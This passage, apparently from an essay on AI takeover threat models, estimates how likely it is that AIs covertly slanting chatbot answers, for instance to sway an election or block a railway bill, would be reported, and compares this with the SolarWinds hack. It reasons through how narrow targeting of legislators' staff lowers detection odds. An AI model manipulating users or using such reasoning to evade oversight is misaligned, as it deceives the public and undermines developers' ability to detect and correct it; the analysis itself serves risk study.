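A plan that needs tens of millions of conversations would therefore almost certainly produce complaints, while one that needs 100,000 would probably produce none. In the earlier illustration, an assistant could have reversed the result of the 2020 election in Georgia by discussing it with about 200,000 voters. At a rate of one report per million conversations, the chance of even one report would be about 18%. At ten times that rate, it would be about 86%. Nobody has measured the true rate, so we don't know whether such a plan would stay secret. A report might also come after the vote, too late to change the result.

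The independence assumption is doubtful too. If one person can't see a slant, the next person probably can't either, because both are looking at the same kind of answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the slant is too subtle for anyone to recognize, and a 50% chance that people recognize and report it in two of every million conversations. The average rate is still one in a million. But after ten million conversations the chance of even one report is only about 50%, and further conversations would hardly raise it.

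But once a newspaper prints one convincing example of misuse, thousands of people will try the same question and look critically at the answer. Each conversation would then be much more likely to lead to a report, and AIs that had planned around the old reporting rate would be more likely to be caught than they expected.

But somebody has to believe the first report. People complain all the time that chatbots are biased, often because an answer contradicted their politics. Ten accurate complaints about answers on a railway bill could easily go unnoticed among these, especially if they were split between the developer's feedback button, a newspaper and friends. Anthropic expected that a handful of unambiguous sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw a model or change it heavily, but an answer that gives a railway's cost and leaves out its passenger numbers is rarely unambiguous evidence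 of sabotage.

The AIs could reduce the risk by choosing their targets narrowly. If they manipulated only 500 conversations with legislators' staff, the chance of a report at the same rate would be 0.05%. The real chance would probably be higher, since staff are paid to check what goes into a briefing. Narrow targeting would also give up most of the reach that made the product attractive, so a more secret plan would have less reason to use a product with a billion users.

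### The SolarWinds comparison

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 combined wide reach with narrow targeting. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence hid an entry point in updates to Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Beginning in March, about 18,000 customers received an altered update. The White House later estimated that the attackers had broken further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, roughly 0.6% of those customers.

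One of the victims, the security company FireEye, exposed the operation in December after its staff investigated an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. By then the altered updates had been circulating for about nine months.

In May, before FireEye saw anything odd, the US Department of Justice noticed suspicious traffic from a server running Orion and asked outside experts for help, as *Wired* reported in 2023. Although the report was accurate and the experts were capable, they didn't realize that they were looking at one part of a much larger operation, and the attack went on for about six more months.

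Manipulation through an AI product would in some ways be harder to expose than the SolarWinds hack. Every SolarWinds customer had a copy of the update on its own machines, so once FireEye published its findings, the others could check their copies for the same malicious code. A chatbot's user has no such file, and the answer they got last month may be impossible to reproduce. SolarWinds' staff also wanted the intruders out and issued a repaired version within days, whereas under full dominance the developer would side with the AIs.

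In other ways, this misuse would be easier to notice than the SolarWinds attack. Hundreds of millions of people read a chatbot's answers, while hardly anyone checks what a network management program does from day to day. The SolarWinds attackers seem to have wanted mainly to read other people's secrets, which they could do for months without changing anything the owners would see. AIs that wanted power would eventually have to get a law blocked, a shutdown delayed or a military system placed under their control, and their opponents would then have a reason to ask how it had happened.
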